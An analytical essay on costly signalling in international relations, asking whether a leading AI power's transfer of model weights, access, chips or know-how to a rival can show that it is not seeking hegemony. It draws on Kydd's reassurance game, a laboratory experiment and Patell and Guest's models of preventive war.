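# When transferring AI capability separates benign leading powers from hegemony-seeking ones

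## The unknown intentions of a leading AI power

When one state leads in a technology with military uses, its rivals have to guess whether it will use the lead only to protect itself or to dominate them. They cannot observe its intentions directly, and its promises are poor evidence because a state that planned to dominate would make the same ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this old problem in international relations worse, because some analysts expect advanced AI to give the first state that has it an unusually large and lasting advantage. The leader could try to reassure a rival by transferring some of its AI capability to that rival. The transfer is evidence of good intentions only if a state bent on domination would have refused to make it.

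In late 2026 the leader is the United States, and the rival with the most at stake is China. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks two American models highest in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the models whose files anyone can download, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The strongest models are not public. Laboratories keep some to themselves, and Anthropic opens Mythos 5.2, the sister version of Fable, only to organisations it has vetted, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

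Chinese public figures have voiced the fear of domination. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (*AI becomes the new arms race*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, was milder. He urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, and said that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

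Signals from the American side are hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety and to maintain export controls, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The United States could want all of this whether it sought only security or hoped to rule.

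Amodei speaks for a company, not a state. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use AI against their survival, gives reasons to treat the firms' capability as the state's. The government can buy that capability, already has military contracts with the leading laboratories, and may draw closer to them later. Rivals may also assume the link whether or not it exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, connected AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, with American state power.

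Washington could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up, which therefore carry little information. They think officials who stress the same peaceful aims year after year may still shift a rival's beliefs somewhat. Even so, such assurances are a weak reason for a country to risk its independence.

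### Types, signals and what a rival can learn

A hegemony-seeking leading power would use a decisive advantage to subordinate its rivals, whereas a benign, or security-seeking, one would not. Game theorists call a state's real aims its type, which the state knows and its rival does not. The leader is the sender, since it transfers or withholds AI capability, and the rival that observes this choice is the receiver.

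Benign and hegemony-seeking powers are best read as the ends of a scale, since real states do not divide neatly into two types. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) breaks the incompatibility of two states' goals into how far apart their preferred outcomes are and how strongly the sender wants its own. A state that wants a great deal but cares little about getting it can be fairly easy to live with, and so can a state that cares intensely about getting something small.

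Formal models usually distinguish hegemony-seeking powers from benign ones by how they rank outcomes. A hegemony-seeking power would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A benign power would rather cooperate, as in the stag hunt. In both games the worst outcome is to cooperate alone, so a benign power that distrusts its rival will also arm and race. Two states with compatible aims can thus end up in conflict because neither can see the other's aims, a problem known as the security dilemma. A rival therefore learns little about the leader's type just from seeing it race.

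*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. This description assumes that states put their own survival and security first, so it leaves out the hegemony-seeking type of state, which is the type the rival is worried about.

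Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one's aims are compatible with its security. Because a hostile state can also claim benign aims, reassurance needs a costly signal, an act that conveys information because some types of sender would lose too much by performing it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals by what a sender loses if it backs down or breaks its word. For Yoder, what matters is how much a hypothetical dishonest sender would lose by sending the signal, and an honest sender need not lose anything. On his account, a large sacrifice is not evidence of honesty unless a dishonest sender would be unwilling to make it.

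A used-car sale with invented figures shows the mechanism. A buyer will pay $8,000 for a sound car and $5,000 for a bad one, but only the seller knows which kind of car is for sale. A one-year repair warranty costs the seller about $500 on a sound car and $4,000 on a bad one. The owner of a sound car offers the warranty and clears $7,500. The owner of a bad car would clear only $4,000 with the warranty, so they sell without it for $5,000. The buyer can therefore tell the cars apart by whether they come with a warranty. This is a separating equilibrium, in which each type of seller acts differently, their action reveals their type, and nobody gains by changing course alone.

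A shorter, one-month warranty would cost $50 on the sound car and $400 on the bad one. Both owners would offer it, so the buyer could not tell which car was sound. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types act alike and their actions reveal nothing about which type they are. Pooling can also occur when a warranty is too expensive for either owner. If the only warranty on the market would cost $3,500 even on a sound car, more than the $3,000 that a good reputation adds to the price, neither owner offers it.

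An AI transfer would have to resemble the one-year warranty, bearable for a benign power and a losing proposition for a hegemony-seeking one. The word covers four rather different things that a leader could hand to a rival:

- Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and a state that holds the file can run, copy and alter the model on its own machines.
- Hosted access lets the rival send requests to a model that stays on the sender's computers.
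- Computing power means AI chips, or time on them in a data centre, with which the rival can train or run models of its own.
- Technical knowledge includes training methods, data and the expertise of people who have built such systems before.

Most writing on sharing AI considers purposes other than revealing the leader's intentions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists inclusive growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage as motives. It also lists a motive close to reassurance, which is that sharing might calm a race by making it less harmful to lose. But a rival with a share of the benefits has less to fear from coming second even if it learns nothing about the leader and still suspects it of seeking hegemony. Almost nobody has tested whether the transfer also changes the rival's beliefs about the leader.

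### Why a rival may act early

The rival mainly fears that the leader will gain what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others indefinitely. Analysts dispute whether AI could ever confer one, but the rival may act on the belief that it will. If it thinks the leader might use this advantage to end the rival's independence, it may prefer a dangerous confrontation now to a hopeless one later.

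Katzke and Futerman consider when a nuclear-armed state would have to attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through superintelligence. Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state because it can threaten to retaliate even in a war it would lose. A superintelligent system that could find and disable those weapons would remove that protection. The state would have to attack before the system exists, because if it could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader would not have a decisive advantage. The likely targets are data centres and chip factories. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps even tactical nuclear weapons, and might persuade itself that the war would stay limited. On this reasoning, a leader escapes serious danger only if its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, if it can hide the project, or if its rivals still think they can win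 the race.

That argument rests on assumptions. Katzke and Futerman grant, without defending the premise, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, in order to show that racing for it would then be reckless. Patell and Guest point out that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary widely.

Opposition here means whatever an unreassured rival does to stop the leader, from faster racing and sabotage up to preventive attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 50% chance of reaching decisive advantage if left alone and a 20% chance if its rival opposes it. Suppose also that the rival values its independence at 100 units and loses 6 units by opposing. If the leader is hegemony-seeking, opposition cuts the rival's risk of losing its independence by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30 units. If the leader is benign, opposition gains the rival nothing.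 The rival should therefore oppose whenever it thinks the chance that the leader is hegemony-seeking is above 6 in 30, or 20%. If the danger of nuclear escalation raises the loss from opposing to 24 units, the threshold rises to 80%.

Once the leader holds the advantage, opposition no longer lowers any risk, so the rival has to decide whether to oppose it while still unsure of its intentions. Yoder argues more generally that a state losing ground needs to learn the rising state's intentions as soon as possible, while its own position is still relatively good. The AI leader counts as the rising state in this sense, even if it is already the stronger one, because its power is about to grow.

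A benign leader can also face opposition for aims it does not have. At 30% suspicion and a cost of 6, the rival opposes the leader, and a benign leader suffers the same sabotage or arms race as a hegemony-seeking one. If it could reduce suspicion to 10%, the rival would leave it alone, so it does not need complete trust. Patell and Guest make a similar point about preventive war, where it may be enough to raise a rival's confidence until the rival is below its threshold for attack.

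This is why a benign leader gains from being recognised. Patell and Guest treat reassurance as self-interested, because war with a peer would be very costly for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. They add that the United States at times during the Cold War shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than the capacity to win. But a hegemony-seeking leader also wants to avoid opposition and, if anything, has more to gain from being left alone, since it would go on to use its advantage. Both types would therefore like the rival to believe that they are benign.

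### When reassurance arises at all

Not every leader with a worried rival has a reason to reassure it. Yoder, drawing on earlier formal models, gives three necessary conditions.

A transfer can signal the sender's aims only if the receiver is uncertain about them. A receiver that already knows the sender is hostile will not be persuaded by words or gifts, and one that already knows it is friendly needs no proof. Public statements do not show how uncertain Beijing is. Gao's warning and Xie's appeal for cooperation are both consistent with an undecided government, though either could be posturing.

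The sender's aims must also not be too incompatible with the receiver's, which Yoder reports as a consistent result across models of reassurance. The greediest states value what they could seize so highly that they go after it at once and accept the opposition, which reveals their aims. The hegemony-seeking power that should trouble a rival is more patient and is willing to behave well for some years to become stronger later.

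Finally, the receiver must be able to reduce its vulnerability in ways that hurt the sender. If a rival can build up its own AI programme or damage the leader's data centres, the leader has a reason to reassure it so that it holds back. If the rival can do nothing that would hurt the leader, that reason disappears, and the leader does better to exaggerate its demands and its willingness to fight for them, as in coercive bargaining. A leader in AI might move from the first situation to the second as its lead grows, and would then have the least reason to reassure its rival at about the time the rival most needed it.

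## How a costly act can distinguish security-seeking from hostile states

Costly signals between states are hard to find because acts that put a hostile state at risk usually put a benign one at risk too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of this problem. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He developed the work further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes restate his model with simple payoffs and test it on human players.

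### Two rounds and two kinds of player

Two players interact over two rounds. In each round, they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, for example by cutting arms, or defect, for example by keeping them. Each player knows whether it is benign or hostile but doesn't know the other's type. A hostile player ranks the outcomes as a hegemony-seeking power would.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
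|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates (exploiting) | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects (being exploited) | −1 | −1 |

These are the payoffs of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and they differ only when the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, both types get one unit less from cooperating than from defecting.

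If there were only one round, a hostile player would always defect. A benign player's choice would depend on its trust, t, the probability it assigns to the other player being benign. Suppose other benign players cooperate. Cooperating then gets a benign player 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an average of 3t − 1. Defecting gets it 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. It therefore cooperates only if t is at least one half. Two benign players whose trust is one third will both defect and get nothing, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

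Kydd's solution is to add a first round with lower stakes. Its payoffs are those of the second round multiplied by a weight α, so α = 0.2 makes it a fifth as important. After the first round, each player sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again.

### The stakes that separate the types

Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round, hostile players defect, and everyone expects this. A player who cooperated must then be benign, and two benign players who have seen each other cooperate will cooperate again. If a player defected, the other infers that it is hostile and defects in the second round. This is a separating equilibrium only if neither type would gain by behaving like the other.

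A hostile player that defects as expected earns 2α from a benign partner in the first round and nothing in the second, which averages 2αt. If it imitates a benign player, it earns α from a benign partner in the first round and 2 in the second by exploiting that partner. It gets −α from a hostile partner in the first round and nothing in the second. Imitation therefore averages t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, which exceeds 2αt by 2t − α, so the hostile player refuses to imitate when α is at least 2t.

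Imitation lowers a hostile player's payoff by α with either type of partner, since it gets α instead of 2α from a benign partner and −α instead of 0 from a hostile one. In return, it has a probability t of getting a payoff of 2 in the second round.

A benign player that cooperates earns 2α and then 2 from a benign partner, and −α from a hostile one. If it defects, it earns α from a benign partner, who then mistakes it for a hostile player and defects in the second round. On average, cooperating earns 2t − α(1 − 2t) more than defecting. As with a hostile player, cooperating brings a chance t of earning 2 in the second round, but the expected first-round loss is α(1 − 2t) instead of α. The loss is smaller because, compared with defecting, cooperating with a benign partner gains a benign player α but loses a hostile player α. A benign player therefore cooperates when α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t),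 or at any α if t is one half or more.

Below one half, the two conditions together give the band of stakes in which cooperation reveals the type:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

When trust is one third, the band for α runs from 2/3 to 2. At α = 1, for example, a hostile player would lose 1 unit by imitating a benign one, for an expected prize of 2/3, so it defects. A benign player loses only 1/3 on average by cooperating, for the same expected prize, so it cooperates.

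The upper limit exceeds the lower one at any trust above zero. Kydd therefore argues in his book that genuine security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", a claim Yoder and Haynes quote and set out to test. But the range between the limits gets much narrower as trust falls. It runs from 0.2 to 0.25 at 10% trust, and from 0.02 to just over 0.0204 at 1%. Very suspicious states have to begin with small matters and judge their size very accurately.

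The types separate because a hostile player gives up a gain when it cooperates, while a benign player does not. Fear of exploitation does not separate them, because both lose equally from being exploited. Unlike a used-car seller's warranty, cooperation in this game is a gamble that brings an immediate benefit if the partner is benign too.

### Stakes that are too low or too high

When α falls below 2t, hostile players are tempted to imitate benign ones. If trust is at least one half, they all do, which produces a cooperative pooling equilibrium. Benign players are then trusting enough to cooperate in the second round without any evidence, so hostile players cooperate in the first round and exploit their partners in the second.

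If trust is below one half, the result is a mixed equilibrium, in which hostile players imitate benign ones some of the time and benign players respond to cooperation with only partial trust. If every hostile player imitated, first-round cooperation would carry no information, benign players would stay too suspicious to cooperate in the second round, and imitators would have taken a loss for no benefit. But if none did, cooperation would be perfectly convincing, and a hostile player would gain by imitating. For example, when trust is one third and α = 0.6, hostile players cooperate in the first round 40% of the time in equilibrium. Seeing a partner cooperate then raises a player's trust from 33% to about 56%, and benign players who have both cooperated do so again 90% of the time.

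When α is above the band, benign players are too afraid to cooperate, and both types defect in both rounds. In this competitive pooling equilibrium, a player who sees a partner defect cannot tell whether the motive was fear or greed.

In another equilibrium, which exists at any stakes and any level of trust, everyone defects in both rounds because they expect the others to. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic, since sufficiently trusting benign players would be unlikely to choose it when they could coordinate on something better. Yoder and Haynes do the same. The band therefore shows where reassurance can work, but does not guarantee that two benign states will achieve it.

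*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models successive generations of players who remember the last encounter imperfectly. It also finds an intermediate range of signal costs in which normal players sometimes send a costly reassurance after an alarming experience. Bad types imitate this reassurance often enough to keep it only marginally persuasive. It still makes conflict less likely to break out, but the same messages can entrench a stalemate once violence has begun.

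### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes ran the game in an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. For each play, they paired subjects at random and gave each a benign or a hostile payoff table. Second-round payoffs ranged from $0 to $1 in steps of about 33 cents, which are Kydd's numbers rescaled. The chance that a partner was benign was one third, one half or two thirds, and α took six values from 0.2 to 2. Between the rounds, subjects saw their partner's move, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

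Kydd's theory gives a prediction for each of the 18 combinations:

| Prior trust | α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Mixed | Separating | Separating | Both types defect |
| 1/2 | Both types cooperate | Both types cooperate | Separating | Separating |
| 2/3 | Both types cooperate | Both types cooperate | Both types cooperate | Separating |

The entries describe first-round behaviour. When trust is one third and α = 2, a benign player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Yoder and Haynes count both types as defecting. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the theory predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose such favourable conditions, partly because preliminary trials that used only one-third trust had produced far less cooperation than the theory implied.

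The subjects' behaviour changed in the directions Kydd's model predicts. Benign players cooperated in the first round at a roughly steady rate up to α = 0.6 and less often above that, while hostile players' cooperation dropped sharply when α rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) but nearly 85% at the highest (α = 2). If the three trust levels came up about equally often, half of all players were benign, so cooperation at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence that a player was benign. Even at the highest stakes, hostile players sent roughly one cooperative signal in seven.

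A partner's cooperation raised subjects' stated trust more when the stakes were higher, and benign players who had both cooperated in the first round were then more likely to cooperate again. But first-round cooperation was rare at high stakes, and at low stakes, where it was common, it did little to build trust. Second-round cooperation between benign players was therefore most common at intermediate stakes, as the model implies.

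Benign players cooperated less often than the theory predicts. Across all trust levels, second-round cooperation between two benign players peaked at just over 40%, at α = 0.6. With trust at two thirds, it peaked at 54%, where the theory predicts 100%. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Kydd's formula narrows the band at low trust, so some drop was to be expected, but it doesn't explain failure on this scale at α = 0.8 or 1, which lie inside the band.

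Some of the failures look like excessive pessimism. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time even in conditions where cooperating was the better choice, given how other subjects actually behaved. With two-thirds trust and α = 0.6, defecting earned them an expected 65 cents, compared with 91 for cooperating. The defectors also judged their partners less accurately. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.254 among benign players who had themselves cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes found no sign that subjects played differently as they gained experience with the game.

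It is uncertain how much of this applies to governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably have more practice in such situations than students do. If so, officials should also respond in the predicted directions, but they might cooperate more often than the students did. A one-dollar game cannot show how leaders would choose with their country's survival at stake, and those higher stakes could make them more cautious than the students.

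### The offensive realist objection

Offensive realists hold that great powers must compete because none can be sure of another's intentions. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) quotes the best-known offensive realist, John Mearsheimer, whose premises are that states "can never be certain about other states' intentions", put survival first and are rational. He concludes that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can. A state in this position treats even a small chance of hostility as a certainty.

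Offensive realists object to costly signals in particular by raising what the literature calls the Goldilocks problem. If a state is insecure, a cooperative gesture large enough to reveal its intentions is too dangerous to make, even if the state is benign. If it is secure enough to make the gesture safely, a hostile state in the same position could make it too, so the gesture wouldn't distinguish between them. They doubt that real conditions ever fall between these two cases.

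Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, develops this argument for military forces. To show benign motives, a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to attack. Montgomery argues that showing them is no easier when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. A benign state could then give up its offensive forces and remain safe, but hostile states also buy defensive weapons under these conditions, so the benign state has to make large concessions to stand out. A state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

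Kydd replies that if a gesture is too dangerous, the state should make a smaller one. At any level of trust above zero, some gesture is small enough for a benign state to make and too large for a hostile one. This is correct on the model's assumptions, and it answers the claim that rational states can never learn each other's intentions. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state cannot ignore evidence and go on assuming the worst, so offensive realism contradicts its own premise of rationality. But Kydd's reply also assumes that states can adjust the size of a gesture precisely, which few acts of foreign policy allow. At 10% trust, for example, a gesture a third larger than the smallest credible one is already too risky for a benign state.

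The historical record has not settled the matter, and both camps use the same case. Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War, while Montgomery uses Gorbachev's arms control policies to illustrate how hard reassurance is. The dispute continued in *International Security*, where Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, responded to Sebastian Rosato's article on the "inscrutable intentions" of great powers. Rosato still disagrees with them, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably leads them to compete.

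Some formal work supports the pessimists. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model a different uncertainty, about whether military technology currently rewards a surprise attack. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of this. A state whose reading clearly favours attack defects. A state whose reading favours attack somewhat less might prefer to cooperate, but it also defects because it fears that its rival's reading clearly favours attack. States whose readings favour attack even less then fear that their rivals will defect for this reason, and the reasoning repeats until every state defects. Provided that defecting is not too risky, cooperation fails even between two states that are each certain the other would return it.

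In many versions of Acharya and Ramsay's model, letting the states talk first does not help. But the model allows only cheap talk, and Yoder and Haynes point out that a model without costly signals cannot refute a theory about them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky raise a different doubt. When states meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's moves, tragic conflicts between two security seekers can be frequent, even if misreadings are very rare. In one of Kydd's models, by contrast, states meet only once, and such conflicts are only a small share of all conflicts.

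*Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) assumes that a receiver's behaviour can change the sender's aims. Benign states then have a further reason to start cooperating, and even to continue after a discouraging response, because they may win the other side over. Two benign states can still end up in conflict. Yoder (2026) argues that reassurance models have been too optimistic, because many of the available signals make an honest sender less secure and benign states therefore hesitate to send them. Hostile states can then hold back as well without revealing their hostility.

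The experiment supports Kydd's account of how signals work, but also the offensive realists' view that they often fail. Cooperation was more informative when it was riskier, and benign players did best at intermediate stakes, which could not have happened if signals were always either worthless or too dangerous to send. But distrust did far more damage than Kydd's theory allows, and many subjects assumed the worst of their partners despite evidence of better intentions. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what international anarchy forces on rational states, but may describe how some people think. Such people make cooperation riskier for everyone else, because a partner who is benign but distrustful may defect. If that is right, whether reassurance works depends partly on who governs the receiving state and how its institutions judge evidence.

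### What the stakes stand for in an AI transfer

In an AI transfer, the first round is the transfer itself. The second is the later period when the leader may hold a decisive advantage and must choose whether to use it. The weight α is the importance of what the leader stakes now relative to what it could win or lose later. The leader can vary α by choosing what to hand over. Giving hosted access to an old model would put α close to zero, while handing over the weights of its strongest model might push α above the band.

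When trust is one third, α must be at least 2/3, which means the transfer must matter at least two thirds as much as the later contest over domination. Hosted access to an old model would fall far short of that, and a hegemony-seeking leader would grant it as readily as a benign one.

Both limits depend on how much the sender trusts the receiver. In the used-car example the buyer doubted the seller, but here the sender also doubts the receiver, because a rival could turn the capability against the leader that supplied it. If the United States became more suspicious of China, a benign American government would risk less. But a smaller transfer would also be enough to deter a hegemony-seeking government, which gains from imitating a benign one only if the rival then lowers its guard and has little reason to imitate if it expects no such response. At 5% trust, the band between the limits runs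 from 0.1 to 0.11.

An AI transfer fits the game imperfectly. Kydd's players move at the same time and risk the same things, whereas the leader in an AI transfer hands over capability first and the rival then responds. Kydd's players also know α, but a leader and its rival may value the same model very differently. The more the leader expects to gain from a coming decisive advantage, the smaller α becomes for any given transfer, which makes it more tempting for a hostile leader to imitate a security-seeking one.

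The largest difference between Kydd's game and a transfer of AI capability favours reassurance. In Kydd's game, the first round does not change the payoffs of the second, so a hostile player can cooperate early and still win the whole prize later. A transfer of AI capability makes the rival stronger in the second round, so a hegemony-seeking leader that made the transfer to look benign would give up part of the advantage it hoped to use.

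## The condition an AI transfer must meet

A hegemony-seeking leader might still benefit from giving up part of its future advantage. If its rival would otherwise go to war to stop it, the leader could lose its whole advantage by refusing the transfer, while making the transfer would leave it with a smaller chance of dominance and no war. Patell and Guest formally model a closely related argument for a state heading for decisive strategic advantage. They find that no sacrifice the state makes in advance can separate benign states from hegemony-seeking ones, so a leader could not prove its good intentions that way.

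Patell and Guest's model adapts two older ones. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a statement of intent costly. They can sink costs by incurring them immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, so that they incur costs later only if they fail to do what they said. Mobilising troops helps a state look willing to fight, whereas the state in Patell and Guest's model wants to look unwilling to attack. The model also draws on Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which treats preventive war as a failure of commitment. On this view, a declining state may attack even if it knows everything about its rival, because the rival cannot bind itself to behave well once it is stronger.

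### A price paid in advance

At the start of Patell and Guest's game, the leader knows whether it is benign or hegemony-seeking ("restrained" or "aggressive" in their terms) and chooses the size of its signal, m. The rival, which knows only how likely each type is, observes m and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not start one, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it.

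When the signal is a sunk cost, the leader pays m whatever happens afterwards:

| Outcome | Benign leader | Hegemony-seeking leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a preventive war | −c − m | −c − m | −c |
| The leader exploits its advantage | −m | V − m | Its worst outcome, below −c |
| The leader holds back | −m | −m | 0 |

Here c is each side's loss from the war, and V is the value of dominance to a hegemony-seeking leader. The rival would fight a leader it knew to be hegemony-seeking and leave a benign one alone.

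Suppose some price m did separate the types, so that benign leaders paid it and avoided war, while hegemony-seeking leaders refused and faced war. Benign leaders would pay only if m were at most c, since war would leave them with −c. A hegemony-seeking leader that refused would also end up with −c. If it paid instead, the rival would take it for benign and hold back, and the leader would exploit its advantage and end up with V − m. It would refuse only if V − m were no better than −c, which requires m to be at least V + c. Since V is positive, no price can meet both conditions.

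If V is 100 and c is 10, a benign leader will sacrifice up to 10 to be left alone, and a hegemony-seeking one up to 110. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the hegemony-seeking leader would therefore also deter the benign one. A used-car warranty works as a signal because it costs more to the owner of a bad car. Here both types give up the same amount and differ only in what they gain by avoiding war, and the hegemony-seeking leader gains more. A leader that gave up 50 would, if anything, look suspicious, because no benign leader would think peace worth that much.

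Patell and Guest reach the same result for installment costs, which a state pays later but cannot avoid, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. The result also applies to many acts that governments might present as generous. If the United States paid for hospitals in a rival country, or for chips that did not affect the military balance, it would spend money without reducing its chance of dominance.

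### A promise that is costly to break

In a tied-hands signal, the leader promises not to exploit its advantage and loses m only if it later breaks that promise. When m is at least V, breaking the promise isn't worthwhile, so both types make it and keep it. The rival is then safe, although it still does not know which type it faces. When m is less than V, a hegemony-seeking leader makes the promise, waits until it is dominant and then breaks it.

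The promise does not separate the types in either case. Making it does not itself lower a leader's payoff, and a hegemony-seeking leader that makes it gets at least 0, compared with −c if it stays silent and the rival attacks.

Patell and Guest find one exception. They suppose that leaving a decisive advantage unused exposes a hegemony-seeking leader to a further loss, r, which does not trouble a benign one. The rival might later build its own powerful AI and erase the lead, for example, and a hegemony-seeking leader might fear this more. Such a leader will refuse to promise restraint only if it prefers war now to both of its alternatives:

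- It must do no better by making the promise and breaking it, which requires V ≤ m − c.
- It must do no better by making the promise and keeping it, which requires r ≥ c.

With V at 100 and c at 10, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 110, and the loss r from leaving the advantage unused must be at least 10. A leader might conceivably fear losing its lead enough for r to reach 10, but a penalty larger than the value of dominance itself is much harder to imagine. The same fear does not help sunk costs separate the types, because a hegemony-seeking leader that has sunk the cost then uses its advantage and never suffers r.

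The usual penalty for breaking a promise is the damage a government suffers when voters or other states see it do so, which political scientists call audience costs. Patell and Guest doubt that these would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it, and other states could do little to punish a country that already dominated them. The government would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it may prefer outgrowing its rivals to ruling them as a tyrant.

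The evidence on audience costs is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which they are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, while Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which they made assurances credible. The United States could raise the penalty for breaking its word, for instance by giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. It could also put assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it did so. But any penalty has to outweigh the gains from dominance, which may be enormous.

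### Why rising states bide their time

Yoder describes a similar difficulty in the ordinary conduct of rising states. A fairly weak state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its aims, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when it is strong. If its aims are hostile, it also has a reason to hide them. Pursuing them early would provoke opposition and put its future power at risk, while a few years of good behaviour would let it grow and pursue them from a stronger position.

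Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had not yet done much to challenge the existing order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperating with American-led institutions protected its economic growth. China therefore found it very hard to reassure the United States. The United States hedged against the uncertainty by competing more, though it did not go to war. Growing power makes a rising state's assurances less believable but its threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing later.

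An AI leader with hostile aims could wait in the same way. It might open its laboratories to visitors, sign declarations and refrain from threats for as long as its rival could still do it serious harm. It would give up very little by doing so, because it could stop at any time with its chance of dominance unchanged. Transferring AI capability, by contrast, would lower that chance.

### A transfer that shrinks the prize

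Patell and Guest mention that a leader could avoid gaining a decisive advantage, for example by preserving a balance of AI capabilities, but they leave this outside their study of restraint. The prize in their sunk-cost game is therefore fixed, and a leader that escapes war is certain to be able to take it. The extension below drops that assumption. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and its inequalities are not a published result.

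Let p0 be the leader's chance of reaching decisive advantage if it makes no transfer and its rival does not oppose it. Opposition lowers this chance to q and reduces the leader's payoff by c. A transfer lowers the chance from p0 to p1 and reduces the leader's payoff by s, but the rival then does not oppose the leader. Suppose the rival opposes any leader that makes no transfer.

A benign leader places no value on dominance, so it compares only the two costs. It loses s if it makes the transfer and c if it refuses, and therefore makes the transfer if

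s ≤ c

A hegemony-seeking leader also cares about its chance of dominance. Refusing gives it qV − c, and imitating a benign leader gives it p1V − s. It refuses if

(q − p1)V ≥ c − s

The transfer separates the types when both inequalities hold. As a base case, suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a hegemony-seeking leader, and that opposition lowers either type's payoff by 10 and the transfer lowers it by 4. The hegemony-seeking leader's chance of decisive advantage is 50% if it is left alone, 30% under opposition and 20% after a transfer. A benign leader makes the transfer because it would rather lose 4 than 10. A hegemony-seeking leader gets 30 − 10 = 20 if it refuses and faces opposition, and 20 − 4 = 16 if it imitates the benign leader by making the transfer, so it refuses.

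The rival must also be willing to oppose the leader after a refusal and not after a transfer. In the earlier illustration, it valued its independence at 100 and lost 6 by opposing. If it takes a refusal as proof of hostile aims, opposition cuts its risk of domination from 50% to 30%, a gain of 20 that far exceeds the loss of 6. After a transfer, it believes that the leader is benign and has no reason to oppose it, and neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

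A hegemony-seeking leader that makes the transfer loses 30 percentage points of its chance of dominance, each worth 1 to it, plus the 4 that any sender loses, for a total of 34. If it refuses, it faces opposition, which takes away 20 percentage points and a further 10, for a total of 30. It therefore refuses. A benign leader places no value on dominance, so it loses only 4 by transferring and 10 by refusing, and it makes the transfer. In the sunk-cost game, every part of the loss was the same for both types, but here most of the loss from a transfer falls only on the hegemony-seeking leader.

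A useful transfer therefore has to be large. Since a benign leader will not give up more than c, a hegemony-seeking one will refuse only if the transfer reduces its chance of dominance at least as much as opposition would. In the base case, p1 must be 24% or lower. If a transfer cut its chance from 50% to 40%, a hegemony-seeking leader would still accept that sacrifice to avoid losing 20 points and 10 units to opposition.

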